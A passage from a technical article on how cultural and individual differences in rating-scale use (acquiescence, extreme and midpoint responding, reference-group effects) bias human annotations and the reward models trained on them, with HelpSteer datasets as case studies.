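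Definitions also vary between studies. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016), in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, measured acquiescence as a person's average answer over a nearly balanced set of statements, which would be 3.8 in the example. He, Bartram and colleagues, in *Response Styles and Personality Traits*, counted only "agree" and left out "strongly agree" to keep acquiescence separate from extreme responding, which gives 0.5. People's scores on this count and on one that included "strongly agree" correlated at about .65 on average, so two papers on "acquiescence" may measure somewhat different things.

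In the model from the first section, acquiescence is a larger shift *a* on agree/disagree items. Extreme responding corresponds to a large stretch *b*, and midpoint responding to a small one. Moving the thresholds closer to or further from the centre would have the same effect. Treating extreme and midpoint responding as opposites seems reasonable, because in He and colleagues' country-level analysis they loaded on a single factor at .87 and −.96 respectively. They compare this factor to a volume button. Acquiescence had a loading close to zero, so it is largely separate from the other two styles.

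Stretch can raise or lower a country's average rating, depending on the quality of the responses being rated. For example, suppose two annotators have the earlier thresholds (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5) and no shift, but one has a stretch of 1.6 and the other 0.6. A good response, with a felt quality of 1, gets a 5 from the first annotator and a 4 from the second. A bad response, with a felt quality of −1, gets a 1 from the first and a 2 from the second. The first annotator therefore looks more generous when rating a good model and stricter when rating a bad one, although both annotators feel the same about each model.

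### What the large surveys found

In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2022), the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing summarises her mail survey of 26 countries, published in 2006. Respondents in Northern and Western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than those in Southern Europe and most of Latin America. Response styles varied too much within Asia to describe them as "Asian". Respondents in China and Hong Kong often used the middle of the scale and rarely the ends, while those in Malaysia and India did the reverse on nearly all the indicators. Japan had the lowest acquiescence of all 26 countries, the most disagreement and the most midpoint responding.

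Japan's result may help explain the ratings of AI-generated music described earlier, which were higher and more central in Japan than in Argentina and Italy. If most of the clips deserved low marks, a tendency to choose middle ratings would raise the average, even in a country with so little acquiescence.

Smith and colleagues gave 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations two kinds of question. In one, participants rated 19 statements, ten worded positively and nine reversed, on a six-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". In the other, they read short portraits of 21 people, such as someone who likes doing things in an original way, and rated how similar each was to themselves, also on a six-point scale. The portraits cover opposing values, so a participant who claims to resemble nearly all of them is probably agreeing out of habit. Although the format is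 known as portrait comparison, participants rated each portrait separately.

Groups that gave more extreme responses in one format tended to do so in the other (correlation of .83), as did individuals (.53). Acquiescence in one format barely predicted acquiescence in the other, with correlations of .11 for groups and −.01 for individuals. For example, the Thai group was below average in acquiescence on the statements but third highest of the 55 groups on the portraits. The Baganda of Uganda were sixth highest on the statements and fourth lowest on the portraits.

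The features of a culture that predicted acquiescence also differed between the two formats. Smith and colleagues measured how each group's members saw themselves in relation to others, for example as similar or different. The table gives the statistically significant group-level effects. An effect of 0.58 means that a group one standard deviation higher on the feature was 0.58 standard deviations higher on the response style.

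| Response style | Agree/disagree statements | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Self-interest 0.61, similarity to others 0.58, receptiveness to influence 0.46, harmony 0.37 | Self-consistency 0.45, self-reliance 0.27, self-interest 0.20 |
| Extreme responding | Self-consistency 0.35, self-interest 0.34 | Self-consistency 0.35, self-interest 0.30, receptiveness to influence 0.27 |

The paper's abstract links extreme responding to cultures that favour self-reliance, but in its results that effect was small and not significant at group level. The effects can't be added up, because the features overlap and Smith and colleagues had to test each in a separate model. The design also didn't hold item content constant, which may explain some of the change between formats. Even so, researchers clearly can't use a country's acquiescence score from one kind of questionnaire to predict its score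 on another.

Other evidence on stability is mixed. An earlier comparison by Smith alone, which Smith and colleagues cite, found correlations of .5 to .7 between national acquiescence scores from different surveys, all of which used agree/disagree or similar rating scales. *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons* (Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras, 2006) varied the wording, scale type and response categories, and found that national differences in response style were not stable.

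A country's response style can also differ widely between studies. Malaysian respondents answered more extremely than Chinese respondents in Harzing's survey, but they averaged only 3.0 endpoint answers out of 19 on Smith and colleagues' statements, the fourth lowest of the 55 groups. Japan also gave few endpoint answers in Smith and colleagues' data, so its reputation for restraint is better supported.

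Researchers disagree about whether people in individualist countries use the ends of the scale more. A study of business managers in 38 nations found that they do. A later study by He and colleagues, which used nationally representative samples from 26 countries, found that they use the ends less. The researchers suspect that differences in sampling explain some of the conflict. A developer who assumes that American annotators are extreme responders is relying on disputed evidence.

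### How little a country average says about one annotator

In Smith and colleagues' data, differences between groups accounted for about a quarter of the variation in each response style, and differences between people in the same group accounted for the rest. In He and colleagues' much larger dataset of 184,433 respondents, differences between countries accounted for 6% of the variation in acquiescence, 15% in extreme responding and 10% in midpoint responding. The shares differ partly because Smith and colleagues chose groups to represent cultural diversity, including several within one country, and partly because the two teams defined the styles differently.

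Suppose one country is a standard deviation above the average country in acquiescence and another is a standard deviation below it. If 6% of the variation lies between countries and scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the first country acquiesces more than a random person from the second only 64% of the time. The figure is 72% for extreme responding, where the between-country share is 15%, and 79% even with Smith and colleagues' share of a quarter. Guesses about an annotator's style based on nationality would often be wrong, but averages over thousands of annotators could still differ enough to mislead.

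Response styles also vary within countries. In Smith and colleagues' study, urban Peruvians gave an average of 1.7 endpoint answers on the 19 statements, the fewest of any group, while rural Peruvians gave 6.9. Both samples were small (76 and 68 people), and the researchers recruited participants through their own networks, community groups and students' relatives. Still, a single figure for Peru would describe neither group. In Harzing's survey, Malaysian-born Chinese respondents generally fell between Malays and respondents in China and Hong Kong.

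### Why people answer this way

One explanation for acquiescence is politeness, since in a culture that values harmony, disagreeing with a statement may feel like contradicting whoever wrote it. Consistent with this, Smith and colleagues found that groups scoring higher on harmony, similarity and openness to influence agreed more with agree/disagree statements. However, people who valued harmony more than others in their group did not agree more, which suggests a shared norm about how to answer rather than a personal wish to please. Groups that put their own interests before commitment to others also agreed more, which the researchers had not predicted and politeness does not easily explain.

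A second explanation is how people see themselves. People who see themselves as consistent may want their answers to express their views fully, while those who think they are sometimes one way and sometimes another have a reason to choose the middle. The individual effects in Smith and colleagues' study were in this direction but small. A person one standard deviation higher in self-reliance gave roughly half an extra endpoint answer out of 19.

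He and colleagues also found that older and less educated people used the ends of the scale more, though these effects were small too. In *Response styles in factual items*, He and van de Vijver (2016) found a more extreme general style among people with less education and weaker literacy, and when there was background noise or a third person present. A company that recruits graduates in one country and a broader mix of people in another could therefore create a gap in response style that looks like a cultural difference.

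The language of the questionnaire also affects response styles. In Harzing's 26-country survey, respondents gave more middle answers on English-language questionnaires and more extreme answers on those in their native language. People with better English also chose the ends of the scale more often. Annotators who work in a second language may thus look more moderate than they would in their native language.

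Finally, some styles may save effort. A tired respondent who looks for reasons to agree can stop at the first one. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different styles, different times*, cite evidence that mental load increases acquiescence, and they found that people answer faster when the answer matches their usual style. But people with a stronger extreme style were slower overall, so someone who gives mostly 1s and 5s isn't necessarily rushing.

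### Rating against the people nearby

People may also judge things against different standards. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the reference-group effect. (A Likert scale has options from disagree to agree.) In their example, a man of 5 feet 9 feels a little tall in a country where the average is 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 feels a little short where the average is 6 feet. On a scale from "very short" to "very tall", the shorter man may give the higher answer.

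The first section's model can include this. Let *r* be the usual standard where the annotator lives, and let *w* be how far the annotator rates against it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely):

*x* = *a* + *b* · (*u* − *w* · *r*) + noise

For height, *u* is a person's height and *r* is the national average. The shorter man gives the higher answer once *w* is above 0.5. By contrast, if two countries' true averages differ by *D*, their average positions on the scale differ by *b* · (1 − *w*) · *D*, so the difference shrinks as *w* rises and disappears when *w* is 1. The distortion also grows with *D*.

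Heine and colleagues began with a puzzle about collectivism, the tendency to put a group's goals before one's own. Specialists on Japan overwhelmingly regard the Japanese as more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires had not shown it. Of 76 published comparisons between East Asians and North Americans on collectivism or individualism, 42 went in the expected direction and 34 in the opposite one, which is no better than chance. The researchers then asked 14 professors who specialised in Japan about 23 questionnaire items. On every item, the majority view was the expected one. (A few answers were "no difference", which was not on the form. Most came from one professor.)

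They next gave a questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone completed it three times, once in its standard form, once comparing themselves with most Japanese, and once comparing themselves with most North Americans. In the standard form, the expected cultural pattern was weak and explained about 3% of the relevant variation. When people compared themselves with the other culture, the pattern explained 31%. When they compared themselves with their own, the pattern reversed.

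Participants may have been repeating stereotypes, since the questions named the two cultures. A third study avoided this problem by using answers to standard questionnaires from over 1,700 people. Asian-Canadians described themselves as less independent and more interdependent than European-Canadians, and Japanese who had never lived in the West differed in the same way from those who had. The groups in each comparison lived in the same country, so they presumably judged themselves by the same standard. The overall pattern was absent between Canada and Japan, where the difference should have been larger. This is good evidence for the effect, although the differences within each country explained only about 4% of the variation.

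*What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* supports the same conclusion using conscientiousness. Behavioural and demographic predictors of conscientiousness correlated strongly with perceptions of national character, but not with national averages of self-rated conscientiousness.

A more recent preprint, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, disputes the effect. It compares national wealth with people's ratings of their own social and economic position in two long-running surveys of many countries, the International Social Survey Programme and the World Values Survey. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, the two should be unrelated. But they were strongly correlated, with people in richer countries rating themselves higher. The preprint concludes that people everywhere interpret the scale in the same absolute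 way.

That conclusion goes too far. A strong correlation rules out *w* = 1, but if *w* were 0.5, people in richer countries would still rate themselves higher, only by half as much as they should. Heine and colleagues had stated that comparison with others is only one of several ways people judge themselves. The preprint does show that the effect can be too small to hide a big difference, and national wealth differs enormously between countries. Differences in what people think of chatbots are probably much smaller relative to the noise.

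When annotators rate a response, they may judge it against other answers they have seen, though none of these studies tested this. Suppose a model answers worse in Amharic than in English, but Amharic speakers are used to weak answers from every model. They may give it the same 4 out of 5 that English speakers do. The reference-group effect would then hide a gap that developers need to find, and equal ratings in two languages would be poor evidence of equal quality. Asking annotators to choose between two responses avoids most of this problem, because each annotator holds both responses to the same standard.

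### Error to remove, or a way of speaking

Researchers have long disagreed about whether response styles are a fault in the measurement. Some cross-national projects adjust for acquiescence by standardising each person's answers. The World Values Survey does not, and Smith and colleagues point out that this implicitly treats acquiescence as part of the values under study.

One argument for removing response styles is that accounting for them can change results. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* (Möttus and colleagues, 2012) examined whether a tendency to choose extreme answers distorts national scores. He and colleagues report that accounting for this tendency changed the ranking of countries. If a country's position depends on how readily its people choose a 5, the ranking at least partly reflects how people use the scale.

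Other researchers see response styles as ways of communicating. Someone from a culture of emphatic speech says "fantastic" where another person says "not bad", and gives more extreme ratings for the same reason. A study by He and colleagues compared response styles in surveys with national results on a separate personality questionnaire used by employers. The questionnaire asks people to choose which of several statements describes them best, so there is no scale on which they could acquiesce or favour the ends. Countries with a more amplifying style, meaning more extreme answers, fewer middle ones and a stronger wish to look good, had more competitive and less modest respondents. The researchers conclude that correcting for response styles can remove real personality differences.

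Their analysis rests on a few dozen countries, and the personality scores came from people taking workplace assessments, who are hardly typical of the general population. When He and colleagues compared response styles with the Big Five personality traits, the results differed a good deal from one personality questionnaire to another. They suggest that response styles are specific to the instrument.

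Even if they are right, a response style can reveal something true about a person without making that person's ratings comparable with anyone else's. Suppose that competitive people give more 5s. This is useful for measuring competitiveness, but a competitive annotator's 5 may express the same opinion as a modest annotator's 4. Anyone who wants to know which country is more satisfied with a model has to treat that difference as error. The case for leaving styles alone is better when strong answers come from strong feelings, because correcting for style would then make enthusiastic people look indifferent. As the first section explained, the ratings alone can't show whether strong answers come from strong feelings or from a habit of using the ends of the scale.

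### Which rating formats let the styles in

How much this matters depends on what annotators do.

| Task | Acquiescence | Extreme and midpoint responding |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree with a statement about how a model should behave | Yes | Yes |
| Answer yes or no to "Is this response helpful?" | Yes | No |
| Score one response from 1 to 5 | Not strictly, though a habit of marking high has the same effect | Yes |
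| Pick A or B and say how much better it is | No direct route | Yes |
| Pick A or B | No direct route | No |

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. If a survey asks people whether "an AI should always respect tradition", a country where people agree readily will look traditional. If the same survey also asks whether an AI should challenge tradition, that country may look progressive too. Asking people to choose between responses A and B avoids this problem because neither option expresses agreement. The problem returns if the question becomes "Is response A better than response B?" with yes and no as the options. Harzing and colleagues found in a later study that ranking removed the response styles they had found on rating scales.

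Extreme and midpoint responding can affect both pointwise ratings and stated strength of preference. Two annotators may prefer A equally, but one calls it "much better" and the other "slightly better". Averaged over a country, this looks like a difference in how much people care. If the scale also offers "about the same", a cautious annotator may choose it for a mild preference, so even the direction of the preference is lost. A scale without that option would keep the direction, but it would also force annotators who see no difference to report one.

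Very little of this evidence comes from ratings of model outputs. The studies of response styles above used questionnaires, mostly about people's own values, beliefs and personalities, and judging a chatbot's answer is a different task. Smith and colleagues found that extreme responding was similar in both of their formats, so it could plausibly carry over to ratings of model outputs, but both formats asked people about themselves. Their results give no such reason to expect a country's acquiescence to carry over, even to agree/disagree items about AI.

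One of the few counts of extreme ratings of model output comes from the study of AI-generated music, where Japanese listeners used the ends of the scale little more than half as often as the others. The gap is large and in the direction expected from Harzing's survey. But the ratings were all about how people heard music, not about many unrelated topics, so the count mixes response style with what listeners heard. Anyone with pointwise ratings of chatbot responses can compute the same shares by country. Unless the countries rated the same varied set of responses, though, the one with more 1s and 5s may have seen more terrible and excellent answers.

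## How differences in scale use pass into a reward model

Whether an annotator's rating habits affect the language model depends on how the developer uses the ratings. Some developers average pointwise ratings and train the reward model to predict the average. Others convert pointwise ratings into pairs and train the reward model to predict which response scored higher. Others collect pairwise comparisons in which annotators also report how strongly they prefer the chosen response, then train on both the choice and the strength.

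### Averaging pointwise ratings

A developer can average several annotators' ratings of a response, then train a reward model to predict that average from the text. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained models of this kind on English data by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Squared error is lowest when the model predicts the mean rating, so anything that shifts the mean also shifts the reward.

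In an invented example, two groups of the same size, E and M, both rate a blunt response (A) and a tactful one (B). E prefers A as strongly as M prefers B, but M uses a narrower range of the scale.

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group E | 5 | 3 | A ahead by 2 |
| Group M | 3 | 4 | B ahead by 1 |
| Pooled mean | 4.0 | 3.5 | A ahead by 0.5 |

Suppose group E prefers response A, group M prefers response B, and the groups are the same size. A vote would end in a tie, but a reward model trained on the pooled ratings can still learn that A is better. In the first section's model, the gap between a group's ratings is its stretch *b* times the difference it feels between the responses. If both groups feel a difference of 1 unit, but *b* is 2 for E and 1 for M, the pooled gap is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 in favour of A. Standardising each annotator's ratings first would restore the tie. However, it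 would also produce a tie if M really cared half as much as E, in which case A arguably ought to win.

M's general strictness or generosity does not affect the result. Adding 1 to all of M's ratings gives A a 4 and B a 5, and the pooled means become 4.5 and 4.0. The gap is still 0.5 because both groups rated both responses, so the extra point raised both means equally.

Multilingual data usually lacks this protection because each language group rates only responses in its own language. The table shows the effect of the same extra point when each group rates only one of the two responses.

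| Who rates what | M's ratings as given | M's ratings plus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups rate both | A 4.0, B 3.5: A wins | A 4.5, B 4.0: A wins |
| E rates only A, M rates only B | A 5, B 4: A wins | A 5, B 5: tie |
| E rates only B, M rates only A | A 3, B 3: tie | A 4, B 3: A wins |

A shift of *s* in M's ratings changes A's lead over B by *s* times the difference between M's share of A's ratings and M's share of B's. If the developer assigns responses to annotators at random, the two shares are about equal and the shift nearly cancels. If each group rates only its own responses, one share is 1 and the other is 0, so the lead changes by the full size of the shift.

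A reward model can learn to score Hindi responses a point lower than French ones, but this matters little if Hindi responses are compared only with each other. In the training method that worked best for Wang and colleagues, the language model wrote four responses to each prompt. The method then subtracted the average reward of the other three from each response's reward, which cancels out a constant penalty on Hindi.

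A shift in ratings between groups of annotators still matters if the developer uses the reward model to select training examples with a fixed cut-off, a use for which Wang and colleagues recommend models that predict ratings. A cut-off of 3.5 would discard more Hindi responses than French ones because Hindi annotators mark strictly. The shift can also become associated with a feature other than language. If Spanish and Mexican annotators both rate Spanish text and the more generous group happens to see more tactful responses, the reward model may learn to reward tact.

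The subtraction does not remove differences in how much of the scale annotators use. If annotators in one language keep to the middle of the scale, the rewards for good and bad responses in that language are close together. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and small differences in reward do less to offset it. The language model would therefore learn less from the preferences of people who use less of the scale.

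Individual annotators differ enough for this to matter. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, annotators' mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated a shift and a stretch for each of 1,394 people in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for both reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Adjusting for the shift alone reduced it by 7.5%, and adjusting for the stretch alone by only 0.7%.

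Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained these differences. After correction for multiple tests, only gender had an effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in people's shifts. This is some evidence that scale use is mostly an individual matter. But a test by region can miss differences between countries in the same region with opposite habits, and small average differences between countries can still bias a reward model trained on thousands of ratings. Raj's stretch measures how much a person's score rises with the reward model's score, so it reflects taste as well as scale use. Someone who uses the whole scale but has unusual tastes will appear to have a small stretch.

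### Turning scores into pairs

Developers can avoid some of these problems by keeping only the order of the scores. If one response got a 5 and another a 3, the pair enters the training data with the first marked as preferred.

The result depends on whether the developer averages the scores before or after converting them into preferences. In the example, averaging first gives 4.0 for A and 3.5 for B, which become a single pair with A preferred and no record that half the annotators chose B. Converting each annotator's scores first gives equal numbers of votes for A and B, which is the correct result, and also removes the shift. If different people rated A and B, no annotator's scores can be converted this way, and the shift becomes part of the label.

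Scale use also affects how many pairs a group contributes. In the first section's example, two groups had the same opinions of five responses, but Group 1 rated them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and Group 2 rated them 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Five responses make ten pairs. Group 1's scores differ in all ten, but Group 2's are tied in two, so Group 2 supplies only eight. If the developer also requires a gap of at least two points, to be sure that the preference is real, Group 1 supplies six pairs and Group 2 supplies two.

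Annotators often prefer one of two responses that they scored equally, so discarding ties can discard real preferences. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and also compared the two directly. When the two helpfulness scores were equal, the annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues report that pairs made from scores were comparatively poor training data in their early experiments. They suspect people have different expectations when they rate a response alone.

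### What a plain choice removes and what it leaves

Asking annotators for a choice in the first place avoids the conversion. The Bradley-Terry model, introduced in the first section, turns the choices into rewards. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model gives each response a positive strength *p*, and the probability of choosing A over B is *p*<sub>A</sub> / (*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>). Writing each strength as e<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* is the reward, turns this into

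*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. A response with a reward one point higher than another's is e (about 2.7) times as likely to win the comparison as to lose it. *Tournesol* (2021), which describes a platform where volunteers compare videos, gives this usual interpretation of a unit.

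Groups can differ in how closely their choices follow the difference in reward. A slope *k* for each group *g* expresses this:

*P*<sub>*g*</sub>(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*k*<sub>*g*</sub>(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

The formula has no shift term because a shift changes the ratings of both responses equally, so it cancels when a rater chooses between them. The slope is the stretch divided by the amount of noise, since a choice shows only whether the felt difference was large enough to outweigh the noise. Careless answers and disagreement within the group both lower the slope.

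Standard reward models have no *k*<sub>*g*</sub> and treat everyone's choices alike, which lets consistent groups outweigh inconsistent ones. Suppose E favours A by one unit and M favours B by one unit, but E has a slope of 2 and M a slope of 0.5. Annotators in E choose A 88% of the time, and annotators in M choose B 62% of the time. Across both groups, A wins 63% of the comparisons, so the model gives A a reward 0.53 higher than B's. This lead is almost the same as in the averaged ratings, even though these annotators only chose between A and B and did not use a rating scale.

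*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes the related point that label accuracy depends on both the annotators' ability and the size of the differences they judge. A developer can estimate parameters for each annotator, as *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) did for clinicians' judgements about mental healthcare. But a low slope does not show whether a group's members are careless or disagree with each other, and reweighting their choices makes sense only if the developer knows which.

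Choices between responses, like ratings, cannot put different languages on one scale without shared items. Adding 10 to the reward of every Hindi response would not change any predicted choice between Hindi responses. Wang and colleagues warn that a Bradley-Terry score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Their best model's scores on one benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* notes that the theory does not require both responses to answer the same prompt, so bilingual annotators could in principle link the languages by comparing a Hindi response with a French one, although this would be an unusual comparison to ask for.

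The unit of reward is arbitrary too. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) had to keep rescaling its rewards to a fixed spread, because comparisons alone did not determine one. So when groups' preferences are compared, a plain choice counts mild and strong preferences equally. This keeps a group that answers with restraint from being underweighted, but it also gives no extra weight to a group that has much more at stake.

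### What happens when annotators state a strength

When comparing two responses, the HelpSteer2 annotators chose "slightly better", "better" or "much better", which Wang and colleagues coded as 1, 2 and 3. A training procedure can use this number *m* in several ways. In the formulas below, *d* is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, and σ(*x*) is the function 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) from the Bradley-Terry model. Training minimizes the loss.

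- Regular loss: −log σ(*d*)
- Margin loss: −log σ(*d* − *m*)
- Scaled loss: −*m* · log σ(*d*)

The regular loss does not use the strength of the annotator's preference. The margin loss, which Meta introduced for its Llama 2 model, requires a larger gap in reward when the annotator stated a stronger preference. The scaled loss gives a "much better" judgement three times the weight of a "slightly better" one. Some developers use steeper weights. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme from the INF-ORM reward model with weights of 1, 3 and 10.

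All of these bring the stretch back. In the running example, E's scores differ by two points and M's by one, so suppose that E calls A "better" and M calls B "slightly better". A reward model trained on these two judgements alone would arrive at the following rewards:

| Training loss | A's lead in reward | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0 | 50% |
| Margin (2 and 1) | 0.50 | 62% |
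| Scaled (2 and 1) | 0.69 | 67% |
| Scaled with INF-ORM weights (3 and 1) | 1.10 | 75% |

The scaled loss counts E's preference twice and M's once, which gives the 67%. The margin loss pushes A to lead by 2 and B to lead by 1, and these balance when A leads by (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. This equals the gap between the averaged ratings, so a developer who moves from pointwise ratings to comparisons with a margin loss may not have reduced the effect of differences in scale use at all.

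*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises such losses because the developer picks the numbers by hand, with no account of how people decide between "better" and "much better". It recommends ordinal regression, which estimates the thresholds between the labels from the data. This is an improvement, but a single set of thresholds would still misestimate preferences if one group says "better" where another says "much better" for the same strength of preference, so the model would need separate thresholds for each group.

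Stated preference strength carries useful information, at least within one pool of annotators. On RewardBench, an English test of reward models, Wang and colleagues' scaled loss reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for both the regular and the margin loss. For the report on the language model *Command A* (2025), annotators compared models on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but taking the strengths into account did not change the models' ranking. This result is reassuring for model rankings, but the report did not compare annotators from different countries.

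Accuracy tests are also poorly suited to finding the problem. Raj points out that multiplying two scores by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to both, leaves their order unchanged. In PRISM, the share of pairs in the right order was 68.34% both with and without the personal corrections. A reward model can therefore score perfectly on a benchmark that checks only which response scores higher, even if the gaps between its scores in one language are half as large as they should be.

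### Ties and disagreement

Differences in scale use can also enter a reward model through the tie option, because annotators vary in the smallest difference they count as a preference. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some annotators never declared a tie, while others did so in up to 25.7% of comparisons. *SoliReward* (2025), a study of reward models for generated video, notes that it is difficult to define a standard threshold for everyone to follow.

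*Tournesol* points out that, under the Bradley-Terry model, reporting a tie has the same effect as not taking part. If a cautious group reports its mild preferences as ties, those preferences therefore have no effect. Evaluations often count a tie as half a win, as in the evaluation of Command A. Suppose a model wins 60 comparisons and loses 40, a win rate of 60%. If a more cautious group had the same preferences but reported half of the wins and half of the losses as ties, the win rate would be (30 + 25)/100 = 55%, and the group would seem to like the model less.

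Wang and colleagues left out the tie option for HelpSteer2 to discourage noncommittal ratings, but *SoliReward* argues that forcing a choice between near-equal responses adds noise. A forced choice can also add bias, depending on the guidelines. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter response if two seem tied, so a group that sees more ties would choose shorter responses more often.

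Filters that remove pairs on which annotators disagree also depend on how people use the scale. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0 option. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements and removed the pair if these were more than two points apart. They then rounded the average to a whole number and excluded pairs that rounded to 0 from training.

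Suppose that four annotators answer 1, 1, 3 and −1. Three of them prefer the second response, but the 3 and the −1 are equally far from the two 1s, so the rule could discard either as the outlier. If it discards the 3, the remaining ratings average 0.33, which rounds to 0, and the pair is dropped from training. If the annotator who answered 3 had come from a culture where people speak more mildly and had answered 1 instead, the rule would have kept the three 1s and the pair would have stayed in training.

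The rules also exclude any pair on which the three remaining judgements point in different directions. Such judgements are either more than two points apart or each 1 or −1, in which case the average rounds to 0. The reward model is therefore trained only on pairs on which the remaining annotators were unanimous. With five annotators, a three-to-two split can pass as unanimous because the filter drops the two dissenters. If the dissenters regularly come from the same country, that country's preferences are lost from the training data.

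Weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.489 for the raw HelpSteer2 judgements. It rose to 0.843 after the first two filtering steps and to 0.878 without the zeros. The high final figure therefore reflects the filtering more than the annotators' agreement. Keeping the disagreement in the data may not be enough. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave disputed and undisputed pairs similar reward gaps, even when trained on all the annotators' labels.

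### The case of HelpSteer3-Preference

HelpSteer3-Preference, the successor to HelpSteer2, shows how hard it is to recognise a difference in scale use in real data. It contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues took responses from two of 17 language models, and three to five annotators compared them on the same scale as in HelpSteer2, from −3 to 3. The researchers also applied nearly the same filters. They published the zeros but left them out of training.

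The dataset has three English subsets (general, science and engineering, and code) and a multilingual subset of 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual comparisons, followed by Korean, French and Spanish at about 10% each. The overall preferences in the English subsets have two peaks, near −2 and 2, so annotators typically called one response "better", whereas the multilingual preferences have a single peak near 0. The averages are all close to zero, so the standard deviation roughly measures how strong a typical preference is.

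| Data | Language | Vendor | Source of prompts | Peaks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | English | Scale AI | WildChat | Near −2 and 2 | 2.04 |
| Science and engineering | English | Scale AI | WildChat | Near −2 and 2 | 2.06 |
| Code | English | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near −2 and 2 | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | 13 others | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 | 1.70 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | English | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 0 | 1.72 |

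Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the multilingual result besides a cultural preference for moderate answers. One is the vendor, the company that recruits and manages the annotators. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give strong judgements, while Translated's annotators hedged more often. The other is the prompts from ShareGPT, which date from a time when models were weaker, especially outside English. Users may therefore have asked easier questions, which many models now answer about equally well. In that case, the annotators were right to report small differences.

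The other rows of the table do not show which explanation is correct. HelpSteer2-Preference is in English and came from Scale AI, yet its distribution looks like the multilingual one. So a central peak can occur without a change of language or vendor, which favours the prompts as the explanation. But the code subset's prompts also came from ShareGPT, and its distribution has two peaks. That favours the vendor, unless code is a special case because a program that fails is clearly worse than one that runs. Scale AI may also have changed its training between the two projects, and the responses came from different sets of models.

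The code subset is also some evidence against a simple cultural explanation. About 20% of its annotators were in India, 15% in Egypt and 25% in the United States, and the preferences were still mostly strong. The standard deviation was only slightly larger in the general subset, where 85% of annotators were in the United States, Britain and Canada. But the code annotators had software engineering experience and were judging English text about code, so they may not answer as other people in their countries would when judging a letter in Hindi or Arabic.

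The filters probably exaggerate the contrast. No annotator could choose 0, so a 0 in the published data means that annotators disagreed about which response was "slightly better". If two annotators answer 1 and one answers −1, the pair appears as a 0. If they answer 2, 2 and −2, the filters remove the pair because the ratings are four points apart. A group that hedges therefore gets a taller peak at 0 than an equally divided group that gives stronger ratings.

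The multilingual subset differs from the general one in vendor, prompts and language, so the data cannot show which one is responsible, and a larger sample of the same kind would not help. Wang and colleagues could test the vendor's effect separately by having English-speaking annotators at Translated judge some of the general pairs that Scale AI's annotators had already judged. If the new judgements clustered near 0, the vendor would be the likely cause, since both groups would have judged the same text.

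The cause of the milder multilingual preferences matters for training because Wang and colleagues used the scaled loss, which gives milder preferences less weight. If the multilingual responses were closer in quality, the lower weight is appropriate. If Translated's annotators only used milder words, the loss gives their preferences too little weight whenever a developer trains on all the subsets together.

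Wang and colleagues trained such a combined reward model, and it performed worse than the best separate ones. It scored 78.5% on the RM-Bench benchmark, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on the English subsets and 82.4% for one trained on the multilingual subset alone. They suggest that the subsets train models to weigh style differently. When the worse response was made longer, the English model's win rate fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Hedging could have contributed to this difference through the rule of preferring the shorter of two tied responses, but so could the languages, the prompts or the annotators' tastes.

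## What cross-country studies of preferences found and what they can show

Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer3-Preference to train reward models, so it was unlikely to show why annotators in different languages rate differently. Other teams recruited people in many countries to compare them. Some asked about chatbot responses, and others asked how offensive or unsafe a text is. These studies generally found much larger differences between individuals than between countries. How far the country differences reflect different preferences depends on what each study held constant.

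### Everyone rates in English

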